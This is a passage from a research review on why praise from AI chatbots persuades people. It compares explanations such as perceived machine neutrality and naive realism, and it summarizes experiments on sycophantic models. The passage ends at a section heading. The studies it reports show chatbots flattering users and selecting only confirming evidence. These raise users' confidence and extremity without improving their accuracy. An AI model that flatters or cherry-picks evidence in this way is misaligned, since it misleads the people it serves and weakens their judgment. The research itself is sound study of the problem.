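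In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) measured the behavior of 148 people as they worked through a four-module programming tutorial on making pictures with code. After each module, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave feedback that combined encouragement with specific corrections. One group knew that the feedback came from AI and received it after five seconds. A second group also knew this but waited 60 seconds. A third group also waited 60 seconds, but the researchers told them that a human teaching assistant was reviewing their code.

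Participants who believed the teaching assistant was real spent about 16 minutes on each module, compared with 12 minutes in the AI group that waited equally long (d = 0.61). The difference missed the stricter significance threshold that Morris and Maes had set in advance because they were testing five behaviours. It may still reflect people working harder for human attention, but that reading has a more serious problem than the missed threshold.

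The comparison leaves out the 23 of the 50 people in the teaching assistant group who did not believe a human was involved. These doubters spent less time on the tutorial than the AI group, by 0.70 standard deviations. Combining them with the believers nearly cancels the differences from the AI group, so the randomly assigned label seems to have made little difference to the time people spent. Believers and doubters had similar coding experience and attitudes to AI beforehand, but Morris and Maes asked about belief only after the tutorial, and people who had enjoyed it may have been readier to believe that a human was involved.

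Participants who believed the label also rated the feedback as only slightly more helpful than the AI group did (4.44 against 4.21 out of 5), a difference that could easily be chance. The label may have changed these participants' behaviour without clearly changing their ratings, whereas in the study of 282 students it changed ratings but not behaviour. Neither study supports using people's opinions of feedback to predict what they will do with it.

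Timing can also distort such comparisons. In Morris and Maes's pilot with 25 people, the difference in time spent was much larger, but the supposed human feedback took about two minutes to arrive, while the AI feedback took only a few seconds. In the main experiment, a delay alone led people to write more complex programs.

### Less warmth, but also less fear

A machine's lack of social motives can make its support more welcome. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six studies of support after minor unpleasant experiences, such as a rude remark, with 3,341 people in the United States. In the first study, 600 participants imagined that roadworks had made them late for work and listened to a recording of their supervisor being rude about it. They described the incident in a message, then all heard the same recorded supportive reply, presented as coming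 from either a coworker or an AI system.

People who thought the reply came from AI were less afraid that the supporter would think badly of them (3.00 versus 3.45 on a five-point scale, d = 0.44). They also reported less anxiety (d = 0.57) and less stress (d = 0.37). Lower fear of judgment statistically accounted for part of these benefits. In a second study, people also feared judgment less from AI than from a stranger on a hotline, so the result did not depend on facing a coworker the next day. Raveendhran and Foulk collected the data for both studies in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but a third study found the same pattern in 2023 when participants described real experiences and received live replies.

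The other three studies were about empathy. People expected so little empathy from AI that its replies more often exceeded their expectations, which made the support seem more effective to them. Low expectations could help a chatbot's praise in the same way, if a user is surprised that the chatbot seems to have understood her idea.

These results conflict with those of Rubin and colleagues, who found fewer negative emotions when people thought a human had replied. Differences between the situations may explain the conflict. Being late and getting told off is embarrassing, so people may worry about what a listener thinks, while many of the experiences in Rubin and colleagues' studies may have called more for sympathy. The relief also did not appear when the feedback was about work, as neither the 282 students nor Morris and Maes's learners felt significantly more judged by a human than by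 an AI.

Lower fear could still increase a chatbot's influence indirectly. A researcher who would be embarrassed to show a colleague a half-formed idea may show it to a chatbot, and its praise may then be the only opinion she gets. Raveendhran and Foulk did not test this.

Their pilot study also complicates the three-step claim. They asked 199 people whether humans and AI systems have the capacity to judge people negatively, disapprove of their behaviour or form bad impressions of them. Agreement averaged 6.20 out of 7 for humans and 3.76 for AI. If an assistant seems unable to disapprove, its approval should carry little information. That inability might make a user feel safe with a chatbot, but it is also a reason for her to ignore its compliments. However, the questions were about judging people, and a user who thinks a chatbot would never look down on her may still trust it to find flaws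 in her argument.

### Whether people can enjoy praise less and believe it more

Most of these findings are compatible with the three-step claim, which is about belief rather than feeling heard, liking a company or feeling close to a supervisor. A learner driver who passes a computerised theory test gets no warmth from the computer, but she doesn't doubt that she passed. The researcher could likewise enjoy a chatbot's compliment less than her friend's and believe it more.

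In an experiment reported in *Human analysts or artificial intelligence?*, participants found an evaluation of an athlete's performance more credible and more informative when it was labelled as coming from AI, but thought it took more account of what was unique about the athlete when it was labelled as coming from a human analyst. People can evidently feel that a machine overlooks individuals and still trust its assessment more. This may not hold for praise of a research idea, because sport produces plenty of measurements for a machine to analyse and the promise of an idea is much harder to measure.

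Other evidence suggests that people find a machine less credible, as well as less warm, when it is labeled as AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the advice as less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) when they thought it came from AI. Cheng and colleagues also found that people trusted advisers less when they were labeled as AI. A defender of the three-step claim therefore can't say that people rate machines lower only because they seem cold.

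None of these experiments tested whether people believed the praise enough to think better of their own work. An older study that Morris and Maes cite at least compared belief in feedback with its effects. Lipnevich and Smith (2008) gave college students feedback on their essays and attributed it to either an instructor or a computer. The students rated the same feedback as more accurate when they thought it came from the instructor, but detailed feedback improved their essays either way.

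## The case that flattery works whoever delivers it

On a third view, who gives the praise matters much less than the first two views assume, because most people want to think well of themselves and will accept praise of their abilities from almost anyone. A chatbot's praise would then persuade people for the same reason a salesman's does, and their beliefs about machines would add little.

In the classic experiment, *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them one of three kinds of feedback. One group received praise that supposedly reflected how well they were doing. Another group received praise but knew that it did not depend on their performance. The rest received plain feedback without praise. Participants then reported their mood and rated their own performance, the interaction and the computer.

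People who knew the praise was meaningless still felt better than those who received plain feedback. They also thought they had performed better and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Their answers were similar to those of people who believed the praise was sincere. Nass and Yen add in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* that participants thought the flattering computer was as smart as the accurate one, although the researchers had told them it could not evaluate their work.

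Perceived neutrality can't easily explain this. A machine's reputation for impartial judgment makes its praise more persuasive only if people think it has judged something, and these participants knew it hadn't. They had a clearer warning than any chatbot user gets, but this doesn't establish whether warning labels protect users of today's assistants.

The experiment had only about 14 people in each group. Even if the two praised groups had given identical average ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have extended about 0.8 standard deviations either way, so sincere praise could have been much more effective than flattery without the researchers noticing. A good mood may also have raised all the other ratings. Nobody in the experiment received praise from a person, so Fogg and Nass compared their results with earlier research on human flatterers. They showed that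 a computer can flatter people, but not that it does so as well as a person.

In *Sincere praise and flattery*, a 2023 experiment in which faces on a screen praised participants, sincere praise made people happier than flattery did, and flattery made them happier than a neutral comment. The more participants generally sought praise, the less their liking differed between sincere and flattering faces (r = −0.42). This correlation fits the view that flattery's effect depends on what the listener wants to hear, but the experiment also suggests that Fogg and Nass's study made insincere praise look more effective than it is.

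### Why people react socially to a computer

Fogg and Nass's experiment belongs to a larger programme. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people respond to computers and television much as they respond to real people and places, and cited thirty-five studies in support. Johnson and Gardner (2005), in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, describe how such studies work. The researcher takes a finding about people, such as "people like people that flatter them", changes the second "people" to "computers", and repeats the original experiment with a computer in place of the other person.

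In one of these studies, people rated software more favourably when they gave their ratings on the computer that had run it, as if out of politeness. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, every participant insisted that they would never be polite to a computer. If the same is true of praise, people could respond warmly to a chatbot's compliments while sincerely denying that a program's opinion matters to them.

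The machine heuristic starts from a belief about machines, whereas in the media equation the user momentarily responds to a machine as she would to a person.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation is mindlessness: people are so used to responding to praise from other people that they respond to any praise before considering whether it makes sense. The other is anthropomorphism, or seeing the computer as somewhat human. The communication researcher Eun-Ju Lee used flattery to compare the two explanations. Lee (2008) found that adding compliments to factual feedback in a trivia game improved players' impression of the computer and its performance, even though they knew it might be wrong. Lee (2010), *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers*, reported two experiments on whether the effect depends on how humanlike the interface is, how rationally a person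 tends to think, and whether they are distracted. If mindlessness is the cause, flattery should work best on people who are distracted or rarely analyse things, whereas if anthropomorphism is the cause, it should work best when the computer seems human.

A similar trivia game produced evidence against anthropomorphism. Players liked a computer with a recorded human voice better than one with synthetic speech and followed more of its suggestions, but its flattery was no more effective. (Scott-Sharoni's participants, by contrast, followed the more robotic agent.) According to the University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users' Social Response to Emerging Technologies*, findings on the overall question have been mixed. *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012) raises the possibility that people see computers as human without meaning to, in which case anthropomorphism and habit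 may describe a single process. The distinction has some practical importance because a less humanlike chatbot should flatter less effectively if anthropomorphism is responsible, and just as effectively if habit is.

Experience with computers doesn't seem to stop people from responding to flattery from them. In an earlier study that Johnson and Gardner describe, only experienced computer users responded to a computer's flattery as people respond to flattery from one another. Most computer users the researchers had informally asked expected the opposite. The experienced users also tended to believe that the computer was telling the truth, which could equally support the neutrality view, since people who use computers a lot may trust them more.

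The media equation has its limits, too. Schechtman's *Media Inequality* found important differences between how people behave when they converse with a program and when they believe they are talking to a person. Johnson and Gardner's own experiment put students in teams, some of which included the computer. Among the experienced users, those with a computer teammate followed its suggestions less than those whose teammates were all human. There were only 28 experienced users across three conditions, but the result suggests that people can treat a computer as a member of the group and still value its opinion less.

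### How flattery works on people who see through it

In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta explained how people can recognise flattery and still fall for it. They distinguished a person's explicit attitude, a considered opinion she can control and correct, from her implicit attitude, an automatic reaction she may not be aware of. Their participants read a leaflet in which a made-up department store complimented their fashion sense. Scientific American reports that participants overwhelmingly recognised the compliment as flattery meant to sell clothes.

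To separate the two attitudes, the researchers gave some participants five seconds to answer each question about the store and let the others take as long as they liked. According to a summary from the researchers' university, HKUST (2010), the hurried group rated the leaflet much more favourably and thought the store more sincere. Chan and Sengupta concluded that people first react warmly to a compliment and then discount it, but that the warm reaction remains alongside the corrected judgement.

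Another experiment tested whether the surviving reaction affects what people do. Participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet had not flattered them. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, close to the 50% expected if they had no preference. Of those who chose three days later, 80% did. Chan and Sengupta argue that by then the correction came to mind less easily and the automatic reaction had taken over. HKUST reports that one of the studies had 55 students, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, a gap in this direction suggests that seeing through a compliment at the time may not protect someone from its later effect. The researcher in the first example might tell herself in the evening that chatbots say this to everybody, but still feel surer of her idea by the end of the week.

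A further study tied the effect to people's wish to think well of themselves. When some participants wrote about one of their own good qualities before reading the leaflet, its flattery did not improve their automatic reaction to the store, presumably because they already felt good about themselves. For other participants, the favourable automatic reaction persisted despite bad news about the store, such as high prices and a limited range of clothes, although their considered opinion fell.

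A printed leaflet that gives every reader the same compliment has an obvious motive, involves no personal attention and is written without seeing what the reader is wearing. If it can still win people over, praise evidently doesn't need a neutral or caring source to work. But participants did correct their considered opinion, so the visible motive made some difference. A chatbot without a visible motive might avoid that correction and benefit from both the initial reaction and the considered opinion, in which case perceived neutrality would add to the effect of flattery. The experiments measured what people thought of the store, and liking a flatterer doesn't show that readers came away with a higher opinion of their own dress sense, which matters more for praise from AI.

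### Why onlookers notice flattery that its target misses

People are much better at spotting flattery when somebody else receives it. Psychologists study this by having some participants receive flattery while others watch. The psychologist Roos Vonk explains in the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* that onlookers quickly notice when someone is trying to be liked, while the target is less suspicious. The target enjoys the compliment and has little reason to examine it.

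Vonk's own experiments appeared in 2002 as *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*. ISHN's *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees* reports that college students generally liked the people who complimented them, whether or not they thought the compliments were true. "Flattery works because it feels good when you're ..." Vonk said. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) review this research in *Too Naïve to Lead* and add a less emotional reason. Most people already have a fairly good opinion of themselves, so a compliment sounds accurate to them, though not necessarily to an onlooker, and they don't look for a motive behind it.

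Onlookers also underestimate how convincing flattery is to the person receiving it. Rogers and colleagues ran thirteen studies with 4,612 people, mostly on how observers judge a leader who does favours for a flatterer. Observers often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery. They may have assumed that any competent person would be as suspicious as they were. Someone who laughs at the compliments in a colleague's chatbot conversation may likewise underestimate how convincing she would find them if they were addressed to her.

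But onlookers' judgments can be biased too. Chan and Sengupta point out in *Observing flattery* that people who see someone else receive a compliment automatically compare themselves with that person, which can turn them against the speaker even if the compliment seems sincere. The difference between targets and onlookers may therefore reflect some unfairness in onlookers as well as some gullibility in targets. In experiments on AI, asking people to rate praise addressed to another user probably underestimates how well it works on that user.

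The most direct evidence that people's wishes affect whether they discount praise comes from an experiment about attraction. *When flattery gets you nowhere* told participants that an attractive person had formed a good impression of them and had expressed it either freely or under constraint. Praise given under constraint is weak evidence of what the speaker thinks, so everyone should have discounted it. Participants who were already in a relationship did so, though only if they had low self-esteem. Single participants believed that the good impression was genuine in both cases.

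This undermines the second step of the neutrality argument, as do the reactions of Yalcin and colleagues' accepted customers. If people discount praise only when they don't mind losing the compliment, a researcher who badly wants her idea to be good may believe her friend too. The chatbot would then have less of an advantage with the people who are most hopeful. But romantic interest is quite different from research, and the friend in the earlier example failed to convince the researcher.

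### Feeling understood by a sycophantic AI

Most of this research concerns people, leaflets or computers that could only produce prepared compliments. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with GPT-4o between January and April 2026. They instructed one version to agree with users and support their views. For the neutral version, they used a second call to a language model to remove validating language from the replies.

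When 228 participants rated what they would want while discussing a personal problem, they cared more about having their strengths recognized if the other party was someone close to them than if it was an AI (d = 0.64). Another 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two versions of the AI. Those who got the sycophantic version rated it higher for validation (d = 0.73), for understanding and care (d = 0.54) and for giving them confidence about what to do (d = 0.39), but they didn't find it more informative (d = 0.07). So people may value a machine's approval less in the abstract, as argued in the previous section, and still respond to it when they get it.

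A further 500 people tried three versions without knowing which was which: a sycophantic one, a neutral one and one that challenged them. The sycophantic version was the one that 54.6% most wanted to continue talking to. These people more often said that their choice understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. On the neutrality view, one might have expected people who preferred the sycophantic version to praise its objectivity. But they were comparing it only with other AIs, and a user could still think that even the most agreeable AI is more objective than her friends.

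The longest study lasted three weeks. It assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no AI, and those with an AI had up to twelve conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people's preference for asking friends and family rather than the AI for personal advice was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). Feeling understood by the AI statistically accounted for 59% of this difference, the perceived helpfulness of the conversations for 48%, and good mood for 34%. Greater certainty did not explain it. Because these percentages overlap, the study doesn't show which of the three factors was responsible. Prior trust in AI advice didn't change the main effects, which is consistent with the view that beliefs about machines add little, although trust in advice covers competence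 as well as neutrality.

Ibrahim and colleagues found too little effect on self-belief to support the flattery view. After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic version rated themselves no higher relative to the average person than people who used the neutral version (d = 0.06), and they were not significantly more certain of their views. But Fogg and Nass's participants thought better of their own performance after a single session. The most likely reason for the difference is that Fogg and Nass asked about the task the computer had just praised, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked people about themselves in general after conversations about everyday dilemmas. Praise for one idea might raise a researcher's opinion of that idea without changing her opinion of herself.

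Flattery can also backfire. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) ran an experiment with 224 people that varied how friendly an AI was and whether it adapted its position to the user's. People trusted the AI less when it both complimented them and changed its stance to match theirs. They apparently notice the combination, although Chan and Sengupta's coupon findings suggest that people can say they find an adviser less credible and still be somewhat influenced by it when they choose.

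### What should happen when only the label changes

In all five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, the people who talked to an AI knew it was one. The studies show that affirmation from a machine works, but not whether it would have worked better or worse from a person. A direct test would give people a flattering or neutral reply, labelled as coming from either an AI or a person, and measure how much their own beliefs changed.

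Suppose that when researchers believe a person wrote the replies they read, flattery raises their confidence in an idea by 10 percentage points more than a neutral reply does. If the neutrality view is right, the gain should be more than 10 points when the replies are labeled "AI". If people value a machine's approval less, it should be less than 10. If flattery works whoever delivers it, the gain should be about 10 under either label, even if people say they trust the AI less or find it colder. The replies must differ only in their praise, because an assistant that agrees with a user may also give her one-sided facts, which could persuade even someone with no vanity.

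Equal gains would not prove the third view, because a machine's supposed neutrality could make its praise more convincing while its lack of warmth made the praise less welcome, and the two effects could cancel out. Researchers would also have to measure how objective people think the adviser is, and check whether praise has more influence on those who think it more objective because of the label.

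They would also need many more participants than Fogg and Nass had, because a small experiment can produce a non-significant result whether or not the label matters. Even the simplest comparison, between flattering replies labelled "AI" and the same replies labelled "human", would need about 430 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, assuming the label truly makes no difference.

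## The case that agreement creates the impression of objectivity

Perhaps people judge a chatbot to be objective because it agrees with them, and their beliefs change because of the evidence it selects. The researcher may have had no opinion about whether chatbots are objective until one of them called her idea important. It gave her three good reasons why the idea should work and left out the paper by someone who had tried it and failed. She found the reasons convincing, and afterwards she thought of the chatbot as fair.

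If the people who rate a chatbot as most objective are also the ones it influences most, their belief in its objectivity may have made them easier to influence, which would support the three-step claim. But the chatbot may equally have persuaded them first, and then seemed fair because they agreed with it. Ratings collected after a conversation can't distinguish these explanations. Ibrahim and colleagues found that prior trust in AI advice made no difference, which fits the second explanation slightly better.

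### Why agreement looks unbiased

The psychologist Lee Ross used the term naive realism for people's tendency to think they see the world as it is, free from personal bias. Nautilus' *Are You a Naive Realist* explains that a naive realist expects other reasonable people to share her beliefs and preferences. When they don't, she concludes that they are uninformed, irrational or biased.

Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, use naive realism to explain why people see more bias in others than in themselves. Vanity may contribute, but people also measure bias from their own position. Someone whose watch runs five minutes fast will think a clock with the same error is right and an accurate one is slow. In the same way, a chatbot that shares a researcher's high opinion of her idea seems unbiased to her.

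This is not specific to machines. Before an election, people tend to see a blogger who favours their candidate as more objective than one who favours the opponent. Expertise may not help people much in noticing their own biases. Redelmeier and Ross write in *Presidential Column* that only the most exceptional physicians recognise theirs, though this is a judgment and not a measurement.

Trusting an adviser more for agreeing is partly reasonable. Suppose the researcher is 80% sure that her idea is good. She thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a good judge, which is right nine times in ten, or a bad one, which answers at random. If it praises the idea, the chance that it is a good judge rises from 50% to 60%. But if the other possibility is a flatterer that praises everything, the same praise lowers that chance from 50% to 43%. Criticism would prove that the chatbot is not a flatterer.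 Agreement can therefore be a sign of competence, but it shouldn't convince her that the chatbot has no bias in her favour.

Naive realism also predicts that a researcher who privately thinks her idea is weak will find a chatbot that praises it biased, and one that criticises it fair. On the flattery view, people simply like praise, so it should sway her too.

### People notice bias against them

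*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people judge chatbots this way. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the paper's three experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control with a chatbot that either had no special instructions, was told to validate the participant's view, or was told to question that view and open the participant to other perspectives. A control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5, and the topics were abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

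Participants viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Both had equally slanted instructions, but participants noticed the bias only in the disagreeable chatbots, which had instructions to challenge them whatever they believed. Cheng and colleagues' participants also often described flattering chatbots as fair and honest, according to PsyPost.

The changes in political attitudes were small. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, quotes figures showing that people's views became 2.68 percentage points more extreme after they talked to the sycophantic chatbot and 2.28 points less extreme after they talked to the disagreeable one. People also became about four points more certain of their views after the sycophantic conversation. The chatbot without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, although Rathje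 and colleagues had predicted one.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some sycophantic chatbots supported the participant's view with facts, while others only validated it. The researchers divided the disagreeable chatbots in the same way. When the chatbots offered facts, participants had more extreme attitudes after talking to a sycophantic one than after talking to a disagreeable one. Without facts, the chatbot's agreement or disagreement did not affect how extreme their attitudes were. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

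If this carries over to research ideas, "what a brilliant idea" will make the researcher enjoy the conversation, while the reasons that follow will raise her opinion of the idea. That counts against the flattery view, at least for beliefs about the world. Beliefs about oneself may be different. After talking to sycophantic chatbots, participants more often saw themselves as better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy, and facts about gun control are unlikely to fully explain this. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect after three weeks of conversations, so it may not last, or it may depend on what people talk about.

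In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 novices solved technical problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. One participant's reaction illustrates naive realism. This participant had a mistaken theory about why a model was performing badly, and the less sycophantic chatbot correctly identified overfitting as the cause, which means fitting the training data too closely. The participant kept the theory and later rated the chatbot as unreliable, because "overfitting may not be the problem but [the chatbot] said it was". Most participants could not tell the two chatbots' styles apart, and some of those who noticed a difference attributed it to formatting, tone or depth of explanation.

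People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it directly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones (d = 2.32). The difference was nearly as large for uncritical agreement alone (d = 2.17). This limits how well Rathje and colleagues' term "blindness" fits. But someone can notice that a chatbot keeps agreeing with her and still consider it unbiased if she thinks it agrees because she is right.

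### How true evidence can mislead

Selected evidence can mislead people even if they have no wish to be right. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this with a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. She has seen some data, d₀, and holds each hypothesis h with probability p(h|d₀). She samples one hypothesis, h\*, according to these probabilities and tells the chatbot. An honest source would draw an example from the way the world works. A sycophantic chatbot draws one from p(d|h\*), the distribution of examples expected if her hypothesis were true. She updates the same way in both cases because she assumes the example is a fair sample.

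Batista and Griffiths prove that an example from the sycophantic chatbot leaves the average belief across many such users unchanged. But each user becomes more certain as the examples accumulate.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose users are trying to guess a rule about sequences of three numbers, and give even odds to "even numbers that rise by two" and "any even numbers". Suppose also that one in ten sequences of even numbers rises by two. Half the users name the narrow rule, so the chatbot shows them something like 8-10-12. This sequence is ten times as likely under the narrow rule, so their belief in that rule rises from 50% to 91%. The other half name the broad rule and see random even numbers. Nine in ten of these users see a sequence that breaks the narrow rule, and they drop that rule entirely. The rest see numbers that happen to rise by two, and their belief in the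 narrow rule rises to 91%. Average belief in the narrow rule is still 50%, but every user is now at least 91% sure of one of the two rules.

The experiment used a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Batista and Griffiths showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their best guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. After the first round, the sequences came from GPT-5.1, whose instructions differed between groups. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which contradicts it, though both follow the true rule.

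| Sequences the AI supplied | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose them | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

GPT-5.1 without instructions had about the same effect as GPT-5.1 told to confirm the guess. In both cases, participants became slightly more confident, and very few found the rule. Participants who saw random even numbers found it five times as often. Most of them still got it wrong, but they did come to doubt their guess.

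The evidence about confidence is stronger than the evidence about finding the rule. Confirming sequences raised confidence much more than contradicting ones did (d = 1.04), but the difference in how many people found the rule (8.4% versus 14.1%) could be due to chance. The comparison with random numbers was exploratory, and about 16% of the random-number group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group given confirming sequences. This may have distorted the difference in confidence between those two groups.

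A fifth group used a chatbot that was instructed to validate their thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but not told which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, twice the rate in the group whose chatbot had no instructions. The numbers are too small to show that enthusiasm helped, but there is no sign that praise added to the harm done by the selected examples. This agrees with Rathje and colleagues' third experiment.

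Every sequence the confirming chatbot showed was a true example of the rule, so a participant who checked its statements one by one would have found no errors. The researcher has the same problem with her three good reasons. Each may be correct, and checking them will not reveal the failed attempt the chatbot left out.

The argument does depend on users believing in a kind of impartiality, because they must take the evidence for a fair sample. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a simulation in which even ideally rational users of a sycophantic chatbot can spiral into false beliefs. But people seem to assume by default that the evidence is a fair sample, without any special faith in machines. Participants in *The illusion of information adequacy* presumed that they had enough information to make a decision even when they lacked half of the relevant facts,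 and which facts they had strongly influenced their recommendations. A friend who mentioned only the points in the researcher's favour could mislead her in the same way, provided she didn't suspect him of holding anything back.

### An accurate assistant that people trusted less

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Naveed and Fain tested how people respond to an assistant designed to be truthful.

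The researchers used prompts to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, remain respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The default version had no instructions about its manner, and of the other two, one was mildly sycophantic and one strongly so. The researchers first tested all four on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer. The objective version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

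Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the objective version scored lower than the default on trust (3.73 against 4.26) and satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41). Participants also rated it less respectful than any of the other versions, despite its instructions.

This is what naive realism predicts, but the experiment can't show that naive realism caused the result. Naveed and Fain asked participants about trust, not objectivity, and they point out that they did not vary agreement separately from warmth and tone. Participants may have found the objective version cold. They also had little chance to notice its accuracy, because the questions they discussed have no agreed answers.

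People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions they trusted more and those they trusted less. The objective version may have created more doubt. Confidence fell in 13.9% of its discussions, compared with 3.6% of the default version's, but the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. A second study, in which 198 people revised their own emails after feedback, also found no difference between versions in the quality of the final drafts.

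Increasing sycophancy beyond the default did not increase trust. If agreement creates the impression of objectivity, the effect seems to level off at about the amount of agreement ordinary assistants already provide.

### When a sycophantic adviser pulls people away from their first view

If agreement and selected evidence persuade people, a conversation with a sycophantic chatbot should push them further in the direction they already lean. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found the opposite on average.

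The participants were 1,510 American adults, who each faced ten of thirty decisions that economists often study. They decided, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide money between savings and a stock fund, or what a taxpayer owed. They first said which way they were leaning, then made their decision either immediately or after discussing it with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Its ordinary version imitated products like ChatGPT, and a more sycophantic version also had instructions to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

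The ordinary version was clearly sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, and on average it agreed with and flattered participants in all thirty decisions. Yet it brought people who had started on opposite sides closer together. The two sides' choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations without a conversation and by about 0.81 after one. Both sides moved towards the middle by similar amounts. The gap shrank in 25 of the thirty decisions, and only one increase came close to statistical significance.

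Few researchers expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to assume the chatbot was sycophantic. About 82% predicted it would drive the two sides further apart.

The more sycophantic version, in which 77% of the considerations were supporting, left the gap about as wide as it was without any conversation. So sycophancy cancelled the benefit of the advice but did not make people more extreme than they would have been alone.

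One reason is that even slanted advice contains information. More than a third of the points the ordinary chatbot raised went against the participant's leaning, and it could also do arithmetic. In decisions with a correct answer, participants who had talked to it made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. The two sides also came closer together after conversations in which the chatbot stated more facts. Participants became more confident that they had chosen well, and in these decisions they had some reason to be. In the number puzzle, the chatbot raised confidence without improving the answers. Since confidence can rise whether or not answers improve, a rise alone does not show that an adviser has misled someone.

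That can't be the whole explanation, because supporting considerations outnumbered opposing ones and participants seem to have given both about equal weight. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some sycophancy and allow for it. Someone who knows that a chatbot usually agrees can still learn from it, because she will pay attention when it disagrees.

Suppose two people are each 70% sure of opposite answers, so their confidence in the correct answer differs by 40 percentage points. A chatbot supports people 90% of the time when they are right and 60% of the time when they are wrong. If both people know these rates, support raises their confidence in their own answer from 70% to 78%, while opposition lowers it to 37%. Because the chatbot opposes the person who is wrong more often than the person who is right, the gap shrinks to 35 points on average. Now suppose the chatbot behaves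 the same way, but both people believe it is a neutral judge that supports wrong answers only 10% of the time. Support then makes them 95% sure, and since both usually receive it, the average gap grows to 53 points.

The experiment provides some evidence for this explanation. Participants who used AI at least weekly, and so had more experience of how it behaves, came closer together than those who used it less (p = 0.02). But frequent users may differ in other ways, and Conlon and Schwardmann describe their analyses of causes as exploratory. They found no sign that people benefited from more time to think, or that flattery made criticism easier to accept.

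This fits the three-step claim poorly. If most people mistook chatbots for neutral judges, an agreeable one should probably have made them more extreme, unless its useful information outweighed the effect of that mistake. The flattery view fits no better, because the amount of flattery predicted people's choices less well than the share of supporting arguments did. That share should matter most if selected evidence is what persuades people, but an ordinary chatbot evidently doesn't select strictly enough to entrench people in most decisions. The number puzzle was unusually favourable to sycophancy because GPT-5.1 could keep confirming a wrong guess with true examples. People may have discounted the chatbot's approval while listening to its objections, but the experiment had no human advisers, so it doesn't show that a machine's approval counts for less than a person's.

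The choice of comparison explains part of the conflict with earlier results. Many experiments compare a sycophantic AI with a neutral or critical one and find that the sycophantic one does more harm or less good. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared it with having no adviser. A flattering chatbot could help a researcher less than an honest one would and still be better than asking nobody, because its reply may mention a problem she had missed.

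Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identities are involved, such as in politics and personal conflict. Their participants had formed their leanings only a minute or two earlier, on problems somebody else had set, and had little reason to mind being wrong. None of them asked the chatbot to judge something they had made.

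## Whether the label "AI" makes the same praise more persuasive

Of the rival explanations, only the neutrality view predicts that the same approval will influence people more when it is labeled "AI". The view that people value a machine's approval less predicts the opposite, and the flattery view predicts little difference. The label should also matter little if people are persuaded by the reasons an agreeable adviser gives. But in that case, they should rate an adviser who agrees with them as more objective than one who doesn't, whether the adviser is an AI or a person.

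### The same verdict from an AI and from a stranger

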